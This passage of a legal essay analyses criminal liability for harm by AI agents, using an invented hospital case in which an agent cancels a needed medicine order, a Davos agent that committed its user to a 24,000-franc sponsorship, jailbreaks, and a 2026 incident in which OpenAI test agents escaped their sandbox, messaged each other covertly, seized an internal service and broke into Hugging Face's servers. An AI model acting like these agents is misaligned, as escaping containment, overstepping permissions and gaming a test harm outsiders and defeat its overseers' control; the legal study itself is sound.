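In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a more detailed way to classify what an agent did, for use in American civil liability. The proposal borrows from the rule that employers must pay for harm their employees do at work. Under that rule, an employer remains liable when a delivery driver stops for coffee (a "detour"), but not when the driver takes the van to another city for the weekend (a "frolic").

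One of Yao's cases resembles the hospital's. In 2026 a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. To sort such cases, a court would ask four questions about the agent's logs:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
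- Was the harmful step within the permissions the agent had been given?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally binding or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation?

The sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who chooses their own methods. The man would generally not be liable for those methods unless he had controlled or approved them, but a developer or deployer that set no spending limit might be. In a frolic, the agent instead pursues a new goal that nobody gave it, so the user's liability ends completely. The developer is then liable for a defective design, even if the developer was not careless.

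The hospital's agent acted within the scope of its role, because cancelling the order served the cost target the hospital had set. Under Yao's scheme, the main question would be why nothing required the agent to ask for confirmation first.

Yao's scheme does not carry over to criminal law. A frolic moves liability towards the developer under the scheme, but it might have the opposite effect in a prosecution. A prosecutor has to show that the harm came from a risk the developer knew or should have known about, and an entirely new goal is harder to foresee than a ruthless way of pursuing a familiar one. A prosecutor can still use the four questions to work out from the logs what the agent was doing. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that the company with the most to lose often controls the logs.

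### A deployer's new use

The hospital freely and deliberately chose to connect the agent to its medicine orders, but whether that choice was informed depends on what the developer had disclosed. If the developer had told customers that the agent sometimes dropped useful orders to meet a target, and the hospital had connected it anyway without any human check, an English court could treat the hospital's decision as breaking the chain of causation. If the developer had not disclosed the test results, the hospital would have taken a risk it did not know about.

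*R v Field* supports this argument. Field spent months secretly drugging a man to make him doubt his sanity, and then encouraged him to drink the whisky that helped to kill him. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal accepted that his decision was not informed if he did not know that Field was trying to kill him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* questions this reasoning, because Field's hidden motive did not make the whisky any stronger. A hidden defect in an agent is a better example of missing information, because it changes how dangerous the agent is.

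The developer might also blame the hospital for not checking the agent's cancellations. Simester holds that a failure to intervene can never remove the responsibility of the person who directly caused a harm. Stark tests this with a doctor who refuses to treat a stab wound because the victim is the doctor's enemy. For Simester, both the attacker and the doctor cause the death. Stark is not persuaded that the attacker must always remain responsible, and would let courts decide whether a later failure is bad enough to end that responsibility. Simester and Stark would probably agree about ordinary carelessness at the hospital. It is predictable that some overworked staff will trust a machine too much, so their failure to notice one cancelled order should not clear the developer.

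A licence that forbids medical use would help the developer, but how much depends on what happened in practice. If the developer knew that dozens of hospitals were ignoring the licence, it could hardly have been surprised when another did.

### A modified model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points to American product liability law, in which an injured person must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after it was sold. Criminal law has no such rule, so a court would have to apply the general tests.

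The most useful evidence would come from running the original and modified models on the hospital's records. If the original also cancels the order, the modification made no difference and cannot break the chain of causation. If only the modified version cancels it, the court would have to consider what the modifier did and whether the developer should have expected it. Suppose a software firm trained the agent on a catalogue of medicines and accidentally weakened its tendency to ask for confirmation before cancelling anything. Such training is a normal use of a downloadable model, and a developer that knew its safeguards were so fragile would still be exposed to liability. If the firm had deliberately removed this safeguard to make the agent faster, knowing that hospitals would use it, the firm would be much more responsible for the death than the developer.

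### Users who defeat the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, for example by telling it that a bank robbery is part of a story. If a criminal jailbreaks an agent and uses it to steal, the criminal acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. Under *Kennedy*, the developer would therefore normally not be responsible for the theft, even if it had expected people to try.

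*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers this result unacceptable when the safeguards were weak. It would allow the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks and expect the developer to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. That would be hard to reconcile with an ordinary criminal trial, where the prosecutor has to prove causation and the developer only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. But the distinction between crude and sophisticated attacks is sensible and fits Feinberg's approach. Bo makes a similar point about hackers who put stickers on road signs to make self-driving cars ignore speed limits. The programmer's responsibility could depend on whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the programmer should have protected the car against it.

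English courts would have to depart from *Kennedy* to accept this. A prosecutor in England would do better to charge an offence of creating risk, which does not require a causal chain.

### People whom the agent hires or persuades

AI agents can already hire people through online platforms, including RentAHuman, which was built for the purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical terrorist who has an agent divide an attack into small jobs. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and a third rents storage space. Each job is legal, and none of the people hired knows about the others.

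People who unknowingly carry out another's harmful act are innocent agents, like a nurse who injects poison without knowing it, and their acts do not break the chain of causation. If the hospital's purchasing agent had hired a courier to return a box of medicine without the courier knowing what was in it, the courier's involvement would not help the developer avoid responsibility.

If the courier had instead read the label, realised that a patient needed the medicine and returned it anyway for the fee, that would look like a free and informed choice to do harm. The developer could still be at fault for releasing an agent that makes such offers, but a court following *Kennedy* would probably attribute the death to the courier.

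Cases in which a chatbot persuades someone to commit a crime are harder to classify. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had described his plan to a chatbot on the companion app Replika, which called it "very wise". The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. A human friend who said the same thing could have been convicted as an accessory, because English law punishes people who intentionally encourage a crime even though the criminal makes the final decision. A developer that never intended any crime cannot be convicted on that basis. The developer's best argument on causation would be that Chail chose to act, though that argument would be weaker if a chatbot had deceived a user about the facts or had persuaded someone whose messages made it clear that they were seriously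 ill.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* works through five scenarios, each with a user, an agent, a developer and a hired person, and considers whether each of the four is liable, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, liable only if they were negligent or had the required knowledge or intent in ten, and not liable in nine. The count exaggerates the gap in liability, since five of the nine are the agent itself, which nobody could expect to be convicted. The paper raises a more worrying problem with chains of agents. When agents from several companies instruct one another, each developer can say that the final act was too remote from anything it did.

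### How ordinary people assign causation

Judges often tell juries to use common sense about causes, so it matters what ordinary people think. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about an AI system and a person involved in hacking bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. The second and third studies varied who decided what:

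| What happened | AI's average rating | Person's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 62 | 82 |
| The person asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |
| The AI told the person to hack accounts, and the person did | About 57 | About 83 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose hacking | Under 30 | Over 90 |

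The second row is closest to the hospital case, and participants in that row saw the AI as the main cause. A fourth study added a developer, which participants rated at roughly 80 whether it had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. People therefore seem willing to see a distant developer as a cause, even when they also blame the AI.

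In a trial, however, jurors cannot assign fault to the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame. They asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in civil cases, each judging two of four invented accidents involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

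About 36 per cent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave an agent 65 per cent of the blame for a loss of business data and its company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". When the AI was no longer an option, the victim or the user took on at least part of its share in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed it. This is partly arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises when one party drops out. After adjusting for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements.

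These results can help a prosecutor predict what jurors will find difficult. Some jurors may think a developer is cleared because the agent acted last or the hospital was careless. A judge could tell the jury early in the trial that the agent is not a person and that one death can have several legal causes.

The studies cannot show what the legal test should be. If most people overlooked developers, that could be a reason to correct jurors rather than change the law. The experiments also differ from a criminal trial because participants read short stories in which the facts were certain, and they did not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal jurors do not divide fault into percentages, so blaming the hospital more need not mean blaming the developer less. Nguyen and colleagues studied the company that deploys an AI system, and they leave its relationship with a separate developer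 mostly to contract law. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the ratings of a developer that skipped the tests and one that ignored them. Criminal law often treats those as different degrees of fault, which suggests that ratings of causation are a poor guide to guilt.

### Causation in the hospital case

Suppose the managers knew that the agent dropped useful orders to meet targets, expected hospitals to use it, and released it without telling anyone about the problem. The death would not have happened as it did without the release, and it resulted from the danger that made the release wrong. The developer had seen the agent make this kind of choice before. It was foreseeable that a hospital would connect the agent, and this hospital did not know about the test results. On these facts, the causal chain from the release to the death is probably unbroken, though the hospital's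 managers may be guilty as well.

The prosecutor would have a much weaker case on causation if the developer had published the results and advised customers to have a person confirm every cancellation. A hospital that read this advice and switched off the confirmation step to save time would have made its own informed decision.

The complaints from other hospitals in month 12 provide the clearest evidence of fault, but if the developer published the model's weights, its decision to ignore them may be the hardest to connect to the death. A charge based on that decision concerns something the developer failed to do, so the prosecutor has to show what would have happened if it had acted. With a hosted model, an expert can test whether blocking such cancellations would have worked. With published weights, the prosecutor would have to prove that a warning, or a corrected or withdrawn download,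 would have changed what the hospital did. The developer's lawyers would only have to raise a realistic possibility that hospital staff would have missed the warning or got the old version elsewhere.

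## Deciding who answers and for which offence

A prosecutor who can connect a decision to a death still has to choose a defendant and a charge, and each choice limits the other. If the offence requires a guilty mind, the prosecutor has to find someone who had one, and in a large company no single person may have known enough.

### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to Giannini and Kwik, the car's software could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors had already dropped their investigation of Uber by the time the federal investigators reported in November 2019, as *Are Programmers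 in or out of Control?* recounts. Vasquez later faced a homicide charge, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was easier to prosecute than Uber. The driver had one task, watching the road, and had plainly failed at it. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to identify the culpable decisions among many and show who had made them.

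Yet the driver's failure was predictable. Giannini and Kwik treat the crash as a typical case of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine that nearly always works come to trust it and stop paying attention, even if they know it is imperfect. A company that relies on an inattentive human as its last safeguard should expect that person to miss things sometimes. In the hospital case, the clerk who overlooked the cancelled order is in much the same position as Vasquez, and a prosecutor in a hurry might not look beyond the clerk.

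### When nobody at the developer knew enough

Suppose one of the developer's engineers saw the agent drop useful orders in tests but believed that only offices would use it. A saleswoman knew that hospitals were interested but had never seen the test results. The manager who approved the release knew neither fact, because the approval form did not require that information. None of them consciously took a risk with a patient's life, so none was reckless, although between them they knew enough to see the danger.

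Giannini and Kwik discuss this as the "problem of many hands", a phrase from the political scientist Dennis Thompson. In their example, a self-driving car crashes because of mischief by the people who labelled its data, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board that wanted quick profits. Each of these people can blame the others and say they never expected their small contribution to kill somebody half a year later.

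Sometimes one person did know enough, and a search warrant may help investigators find them. If the knowledge was scattered across several people, more evidence will not reveal a reckless individual. The manager might still be guilty of a crime of negligence for approving a release without asking what the tests had found. Whether that was a gross failure would depend on what managers at careful companies ask.

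### How a company can be guilty

Many countries allow a court to convict the company itself. They use different methods to find fault in an organisation, which has no mind of its own, and each method gives a different result when applied to the scattered knowledge in the example.

English courts traditionally looked for a senior person whose state of mind could count as the company's. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the manslaughter case against its owner failed because the prosecution could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough. The developer in the example would escape a charge of recklessness in the same way. This method favours large companies, whose directors are furthest from the engineering.

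Weigend explains in *Forms of Robot Liability* that the United States has recognised corporate crime for more than a century, and that a company there can be guilty through the fault of an ordinary employee, not just a senior one. But some employee must still have the fault the offence requires, and in this case none does.

Some American courts have gone further and pooled what employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeal court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. By that reasoning, the developer knew both that its agent dropped orders and that hospitals wanted to use it. A court can reasonably add up knowledge of facts in this way, but not a decision to ignore a risk. The engineer and the saleswoman each knew only one of the two facts, and neither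 chose to ignore the risk. Pooled knowledge seems more convincing as proof of negligence, because a careful company would have connected the two facts.

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 instead treats bad organisation as the fault. It applies when the way an organisation manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. The Act covers duties owed in supplying goods or services, whether or not the customer pays, so giving the agent away would not in itself exempt a developer. The approval form, which had no question about test results, would be central evidence. For a death in Britain, this is probably the most suitable existing charge against the developer as a company, but a court would first have to accept that the developer owed the patient a duty of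 care.

Other countries combine the methods or avoid the question. Austria can convict a company if a manager committed a crime, or if an employee committed one that proper care by management would have prevented or made much harder. Germany imposes only administrative fines on companies, and a draft law to go further failed in 2021. According to Weigend, critics mainly object that a company cannot act or make moral judgements, and that fines fall on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. He accepts that corporate punishment rests more on practical usefulness than on consistent theory.

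### Weigend's proposal for robots

Weigend expects ordinary corporate liability to miss many cases involving robots, because prosecutors will often be unable to trace the harm to an employee's mistake. But Weigend rejects the remedy of treating a robot like an employee and holding the company liable for whatever the robot does, because a robot makes no blameworthy decision that the law could pass on to the company. Liability without any fault would also discourage useful machines.

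He proposes a separate statute instead. A company could be held responsible under it only if it had control over the robot, the robot worked for its benefit, and the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the robot, so that proper care would have avoided the harm. He draws on the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis for the meaning of control, which includes the power to design an algorithm, shut it down, modify it and override its decisions. The statute would apply only if nobody could trace the malfunction to a particular person, for example because even experts could not explain it or because several causes had combined.

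The proposal suits a developer that hosts its agent, because such a company has all four powers and earns money whenever a customer uses the agent. It is less suited to a developer that has published the weights, which designed the agent but can no longer shut down, modify or override the hospital's copy, and may earn nothing from it. The hospital holds those powers and benefits from the savings, so under the proposal it would be the first candidate to answer. Weigend acknowledges that a legislature would have to settle which of several companies should answer.

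Weigend would apply his proposal to harm from a robot's "unforeseeable defective self-teaching", but a company is not normally negligent about something unforeseeable. He seems to find the negligence earlier, in using a robot without being able to predict that it would act safely. This argument from prior fault has a familiar difficulty, since a company can know that a machine is unpredictable without foreseeing a death. His requirement that proper care would have avoided the harm limits the rule, provided that courts insist that a specific precaution be identified.

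### What each offence requires

The available charges differ in what somebody must have known and in who is the likely defendant.

| Charge | What the prosecutor must prove about fault | Likely defendant in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional killing | Somebody aimed at a death or knew that it would follow; in some countries, accepting the possibility is enough | Nobody, on the known facts |
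| Reckless killing | A person was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk of death | A manager who understood both the test results and the use in hospitals |
| Negligent killing | Somebody should have noticed that risk, and usually fell far short of reasonable care | The manager who approved the release, or the company |
| Endangerment | Whatever fault the statute requires about the dangerous act itself | The company or the responsible manager |

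Most cases will probably rest on negligence. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, agrees and doubts that a vague awareness of possible damage can support a charge that requires intent. Negligence is often enough when somebody dies, but many other offences require more. The US computer-misuse statute, for example, requires knowing or intentional access. A prosecutor may therefore have good evidence that a developer released a system carelessly but no offence to charge.

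### A draft offence of dangerous release

German lawyers have suggested filling this gap with an endangerment offence. Kızılırmak (2025) takes up a proposal by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf to punish companies that put dangerous AI products on the market without adequate safety measures. A company could be convicted only if its product then caused bodily harm or significant property damage, but the prosecutor would not have to prove that the company was at fault for that harm. A precedent is the 1971 draft of the German criminal code that would have punished the sale of mass-produced medicines without a testing agency's approval, even if nobody fell ill. *Operational Agency* (2026) instead proposes changing how courts infer fault while keeping the existing offences.

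Hilgendorf's idea resembles section 323a, the German offence of getting dangerously drunk. A fuller counterpart for AI agents could require a prosecutor to prove that:

1. The accused released an AI agent for others to use, or kept a hosted agent in service.
2. The agent could take actions with real effects without a person approving each one.
3. The accused, knowingly or through gross negligence, omitted a safety test that a regulator had prescribed for such agents, or knew from tests of a serious recurring fault and neither corrected it nor told users.
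4. The agent's actions then killed or seriously injured somebody.
5. The death or injury was of a kind that the missing test, correction or warning would have guarded against.

The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw a death or should have foreseen one. A court could fine a company or imprison a responsible individual for up to five years, as under the German offence, section 323a. The prison term could not exceed the maximum for negligently causing the same harm. Unlike section 323a, the draft requires a link between the earlier fault and the harm, so a developer that skipped a password test would not be guilty when its agent cancelled a medicine.

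In the hospital case, the results showing dropped orders would satisfy the third element if the developer told nobody about them. The prosecutor would no longer have to prove that the managers expected hospitals to use the agent, which is the hardest thing to prove under existing law. But because the engineer who knew of the fault did not decide on the release, the prosecutor would still need to pool the employees' knowledge or rely on a rule making the company responsible for passing test results upwards.

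#### Is it clear enough?

The draft's weakest word is "serious", because every model has recurring faults and a developer cannot tell in advance which of them a jury will call serious. A review committee in Singapore ran into a similar problem in 2018 when it proposed punishing people who knowingly failed to take reasonable steps when a program in their care was likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public". Giannini and Kwik object that hardly anyone could know all that, and that the committee never explained how probable the harm had to be to count as "likely".

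A regulator could solve part of the problem by listing the faults that count, such as acting beyond granted permissions or sacrificing essential supplies to meet a target. Kızılırmak warns that companies may then do only what the list requires and leave the rest of safety to the state. The third element is meant to limit this by combining prescribed tests, which give developers certainty, with a duty to deal with known faults, which still applies when the list is out of date.

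#### Does the conviction describe the wrong?

The legal principle of "fair labelling" is that the name of an offence should reflect what the offender did. The draft applies this principle well, because a careless manager would be convicted of "dangerous release of an AI agent" rather than homicide. The patient's family may think the label too mild. If the evidence shows that managers knowingly risked a patient's life, the prosecutor should charge homicide, with the lesser offence as an alternative charge.

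The role of luck is harder to justify, because if two companies skipped the same test, only the one whose agent happened to kill somebody would be guilty. Hilgendorf's proposal also makes guilt depend on luck in this way. A legislature could instead make skipping the test an offence in itself and increase the penalty if someone died. Inspectors could then act before anyone died.

#### Is the punishment proportionate?

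Five years is a long sentence for leaving out a test, although the offence would require both gross negligence and a death or serious injury. The draft also applies to anybody who releases an agent. Kızılırmak criticises Hilgendorf's version for covering only manufacturers, since one person with a computer can now create many AI systems and spread them online. Covering everyone fixes this but exposes students and hobbyists to rules written for large companies. It would make sense to require tests only for agents above a certain capability or number of users, leaving individuals liable for faults they knew about.

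#### Would it deter useful work?

Sachoulidou describes a similar offence of releasing an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards. She doubts that it would encourage innovation and thinks it might stall the development of systems that learn. The offence would also not cover the hospital's agent, whose weights never changed. The Singapore committee worried that being the first country to legislate might drive away leading AI companies.

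The draft offence should deter developers less than a general crime of releasing unsafe AI, because a developer can avoid committing it by running the listed tests and disclosing what it finds. The main danger is that a company might stop voluntary testing to avoid learning of faults. The listed tests reduce that incentive but do not remove it. Developers that publish their models' weights would bear more of the risk than those that host their models, because they cannot correct a fault after release, though they could still disclose it.

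### What Britain enacted for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* punishes the narrower offence of misleading the regulator about safety. Section 24 applies to companies that are, or want to become, responsible for self-driving vehicles or for journeys without a human in charge. They commit an offence if they give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fail to supply safety information that the law requires. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent or carelessness, but a company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys, alters or suppresses such information to keep accurate information from the government also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years.

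Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* raises the maximum prison sentence for giving false safety information, or withholding it, to 14 years when death or serious injury follows. The prosecutor must show that proper information would have revealed a heightened risk of "a dangerous incident of a particular kind", and that an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured somebody. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone foresaw the incident, or that the regulator would have prevented it. The accused has a defence if it can prove that the earlier offence no longer had any significant effect on the risk by the time of the incident.

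The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also deals with knowledge that is scattered within a company. Under section 15, regulations may require a company to nominate an individual who has agreed to take responsibility for its safety information. Sections 26 and 27 provide for the liability of that person and of senior managers. A prosecutor would then have a named individual to start with. In the earlier example, the developer had made nobody responsible for passing on test results, and its approval form had no question about them.

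None of these offences was in force on 11 June 2026, according to the official text of the Act, which marked all of Part 1 as prospective. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May, but much of the rest of the framework still depended on further regulations. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

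As a model for AI agents, the Act has a clear advantage over the draft offence because it is much easier to decide whether a company hid a test result than whether its safeguards were adequate. But the Act depends on a system in which companies must seek approval and supply information. The developer in the hospital case gave regulators no information because they had not asked for any. A company that honestly reported a dangerous fault would also commit neither offence, and the regulator would have to stop the release. The 14-year maximum seems high for an offence that can begin with a careless false statement and requires the accused to prove diligence.

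### Singapore, France and Britain compared

Giannini and Kwik compared the Singaporean proposals with French law and with the 2022 recommendations that led to the British Act.

| Country | What it covers | Where it places liability |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore (proposals of 2018 and 2021) | AI and computer programs in general | People who make, alter or use a program so rashly or negligently that they endanger life, and people who fail to control one in their care |
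| France (law of 2021) | Self-driving vehicles | The manufacturer, if at fault, while the system is properly in control; the driver again after ignoring a request to take over |
| Britain (recommendations of 2022) | Self-driving vehicles | The company behind the system for safety and honest disclosure; the person in the driving seat is immune from driving offences while an approved system is driving |

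They found that all three try to draw a clear line between liability and immunity. The line is clearest for vehicles, because a court can usually establish whether the system or the human was driving. Control is harder to establish for an office agent, because a hospital using one may have approved some of its steps and not others. Singapore's broader offences avoid that problem, but they are vaguer, and the 2018 committee itself thought the law needed no immediate change.

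British immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers people using authorised systems that they do not have to monitor, and Vasquez's job was to monitor a test car. Giannini and Kwik also warn that a duty to take over is unfair if people have too little time to understand what is happening. They want tests to establish how long people need, and mandatory training so that users cannot plead ignorance. Both ideas also apply to a hospital that asks a clerk to check hundreds of automated orders a day. Giannini and Kwik regard Britain's disclosure offences as a fairly effective answer to the problem of many hands, since those offences concern a duty attached to the company's own role rather than a distant crash.

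### Leaving it to civil law and regulators

There are respectable arguments against prosecuting developers for such harm. Weigend notes that AI is mostly beneficial and that companies already have commercial reasons to control its risks, so criminal liability might provoke an overreaction. Society could accept some accidents and compensate the victims through insurance. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive already allows a family to recover compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and regulators can order a correction before anybody dies. Sachoulidou prefers to leave a gap in responsibility where the causal link fails, because convicting somebody only to avoid impunity would use that person as a means to an end, but she still favours regulating the risks.

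Kızılırmak answers that compensation does not deter a company that has built it into its prices or insured against it. He also doubts that families would feel that justice had been done if a self-driving taxi killed their relatives and the manufacturer offered an apology and a modest payment. He calls this lack a "retribution gap".

Retribution is a weaker argument than it seems, because a family's wish to see someone punished does not make anyone guilty, and such pressure easily leads to blaming the person nearest to the harm. Deterrence is a better argument, but it does not always require a criminal court. Kızılırmak himself reports a proposal for administrative fines on companies that breach the technical standards in the EU's AI Act, and a regulator can set those fines higher than what a company saves by skipping a test.

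Criminal law is most useful when a company conceals what it knows, or when managers understand that people could die and do nothing about the danger. Fines and inspections work badly in the first case because regulators depend on companies for most of their information, and they may be too lenient in the second. For an ordinary careless release, the law can rely mainly on compensation and regulatory fines, which reduces the risk of convicting the wrong person.

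## Applying the steps to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The hospital case is invented, but a real incident in July 2026 is similar enough to apply the same steps to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, working as agents, escaped the closed test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

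Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and they guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

### The timeline

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The right-hand column matters most to a prosecutor, because guilt depends on what people knew rather than on what the agents did unnoticed.

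| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on a service inside OpenAI's network, then used the service to reach the internet | A team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
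| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Began work on the hacking tests again | Staff restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and collected other people's Hugging Face logins | Nobody stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI was unaware of the break-in |
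| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own network | An alert led staff to the agents; they stopped the test, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The restart of the tests on 7 July is the best place to look for fault. Staff knew by then that agents had taken over a service on the company's own network, and they could have kept the tests off until they understood how far the problem went. The case for fault is weaker for the training runs in May and June, because OpenAI found only afterwards, when it reviewed the records, that training had rewarded some agents for getting around their restrictions.

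Some officials have described the earlier act differently. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. By OpenAI's account, it released nothing. If that is right, a prosecutor who charged the company over a release would be charging it with something it did not do.

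The public evidence is also thinnest for May and June, the period that matters most. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in those months, so a prosecutor would need the internal messages. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

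### Whether the warnings made OpenAI reckless

A case for negligence is fairly easy to make. The test required agents to break into software, so a careful company would have expected them to try to break out of the test too. OpenAI also had precautions available. It concluded afterwards that the safeguards in its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. On 20 July it temporarily blocked all outgoing network access from its research environment, and it could presumably have done the same on 7 July, though this would have somewhat hindered its research.

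The test put pressure on the agents to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The company had trained the main model to be persistent, and a safe way to give up might have prevented some of the trouble. This supports a claim that the company was negligent about other people's computers, though whether the negligence was gross enough for a criminal charge would depend on what other laboratories were doing at the time.

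Recklessness requires a person who was aware of the risk, and the warnings had reached different people. A team saw the forbidden internet access in May. Responders learned in June that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. But OpenAI writes that the messages and their significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who dealt with the takeover in July. If those leaders also approved the restart, they did so without some of the relevant information, like the manager in the hospital case whose approval form had no question about test results.

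The case could change from negligence to recklessness if, for example, a forwarded email showed that whoever approved the restart had read about the internet access in May. That person would have known that the agents could get online, that they had just taken over an internal service, and that they were about to resume a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Going ahead would then look like consciously risking an attack on somebody else. Without evidence of this kind, the earlier signs strengthen the case for negligence but do not establish recklessness.

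The defence would point out that staff had blocked the weaknesses they found and removed login details the agents had misused, and that the agents then got out through a flaw nobody had known about. A farmer who mends the gap through which his bull escaped may honestly believe the field is now safe, but that is harder to believe if the bull has already found several gaps. The agents had found a way onto the internet in May and a way to take over the service in June, so somebody who knew about both had reason to expect a third.

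On two days in May, agents in other training runs had also got into Hugging Face, using logins that strangers had left exposed. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if anyone noticed it at the time, the company could hardly call Hugging Face an unforeseeable target. If investigators discovered it only afterwards, a closer look in May would have revealed it, which again points to negligence.

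OpenAI has conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this admission prominence. OpenAI wrote it in August, expressly with hindsight, so in court it would be weak evidence of what anybody believed in June.

Causation would be much easier to prove than in the hospital case. The break-in came from the same danger that made the restart questionable, and no customer had changed the model or chosen a new use for it. Some Hugging Face users had been careless with their logins, but that gave OpenAI no reason to expect that its agents wouldn't take advantage of the carelessness.

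### Why American hacking law does not fit

Nobody died, so prosecutors could not charge anyone with homicide. The obvious federal charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation, and its main hacking offences require them to do so "knowingly" or "intentionally".

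One of the Act's offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only when the damage results from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who carelessly releases an agent has not met the requirement of intentional access, however much damage the agent does.

Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Justice Department's charging policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the accused knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorised. This restates the coincidence requirement.

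OpenAI arguably did the guilty act. Its own computers were running the agents from 11 to 13 July, so a court could treat the test as a continuing act, like the driver keeping his wheel on the policeman's foot in *Fagan*. But the driver knew where his wheel was, whereas on the published facts nobody at OpenAI had the required knowledge during the break-in. Staff did not link their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week later, when they were already shutting the test down.

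Substituted fault cannot supply that knowledge, because under both *Majewski* and the *Model Penal Code* it can establish recklessness at most. No existing rule requires an American court to treat a careless restart like voluntary intoxication, and even if a court did so, the Act would still require intentional access.

Dating the crime to 7 July does not help the prosecutor either. Accessing a computer is conduct, like driving, and an engineer who restarts a test inside OpenAI is not yet accessing Hugging Face's computers. The engineer also did not intend the agents to access them. If an engineer had secretly set up the test so that the agents would break into Hugging Face, the prosecutor could treat the agents as that engineer's tools, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that this happened.

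### What lawyers and officials make of it

Michael Zweiback, who used to head the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, sees a possible case. He says in the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then caused substantial damage to other companies, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of its developer.

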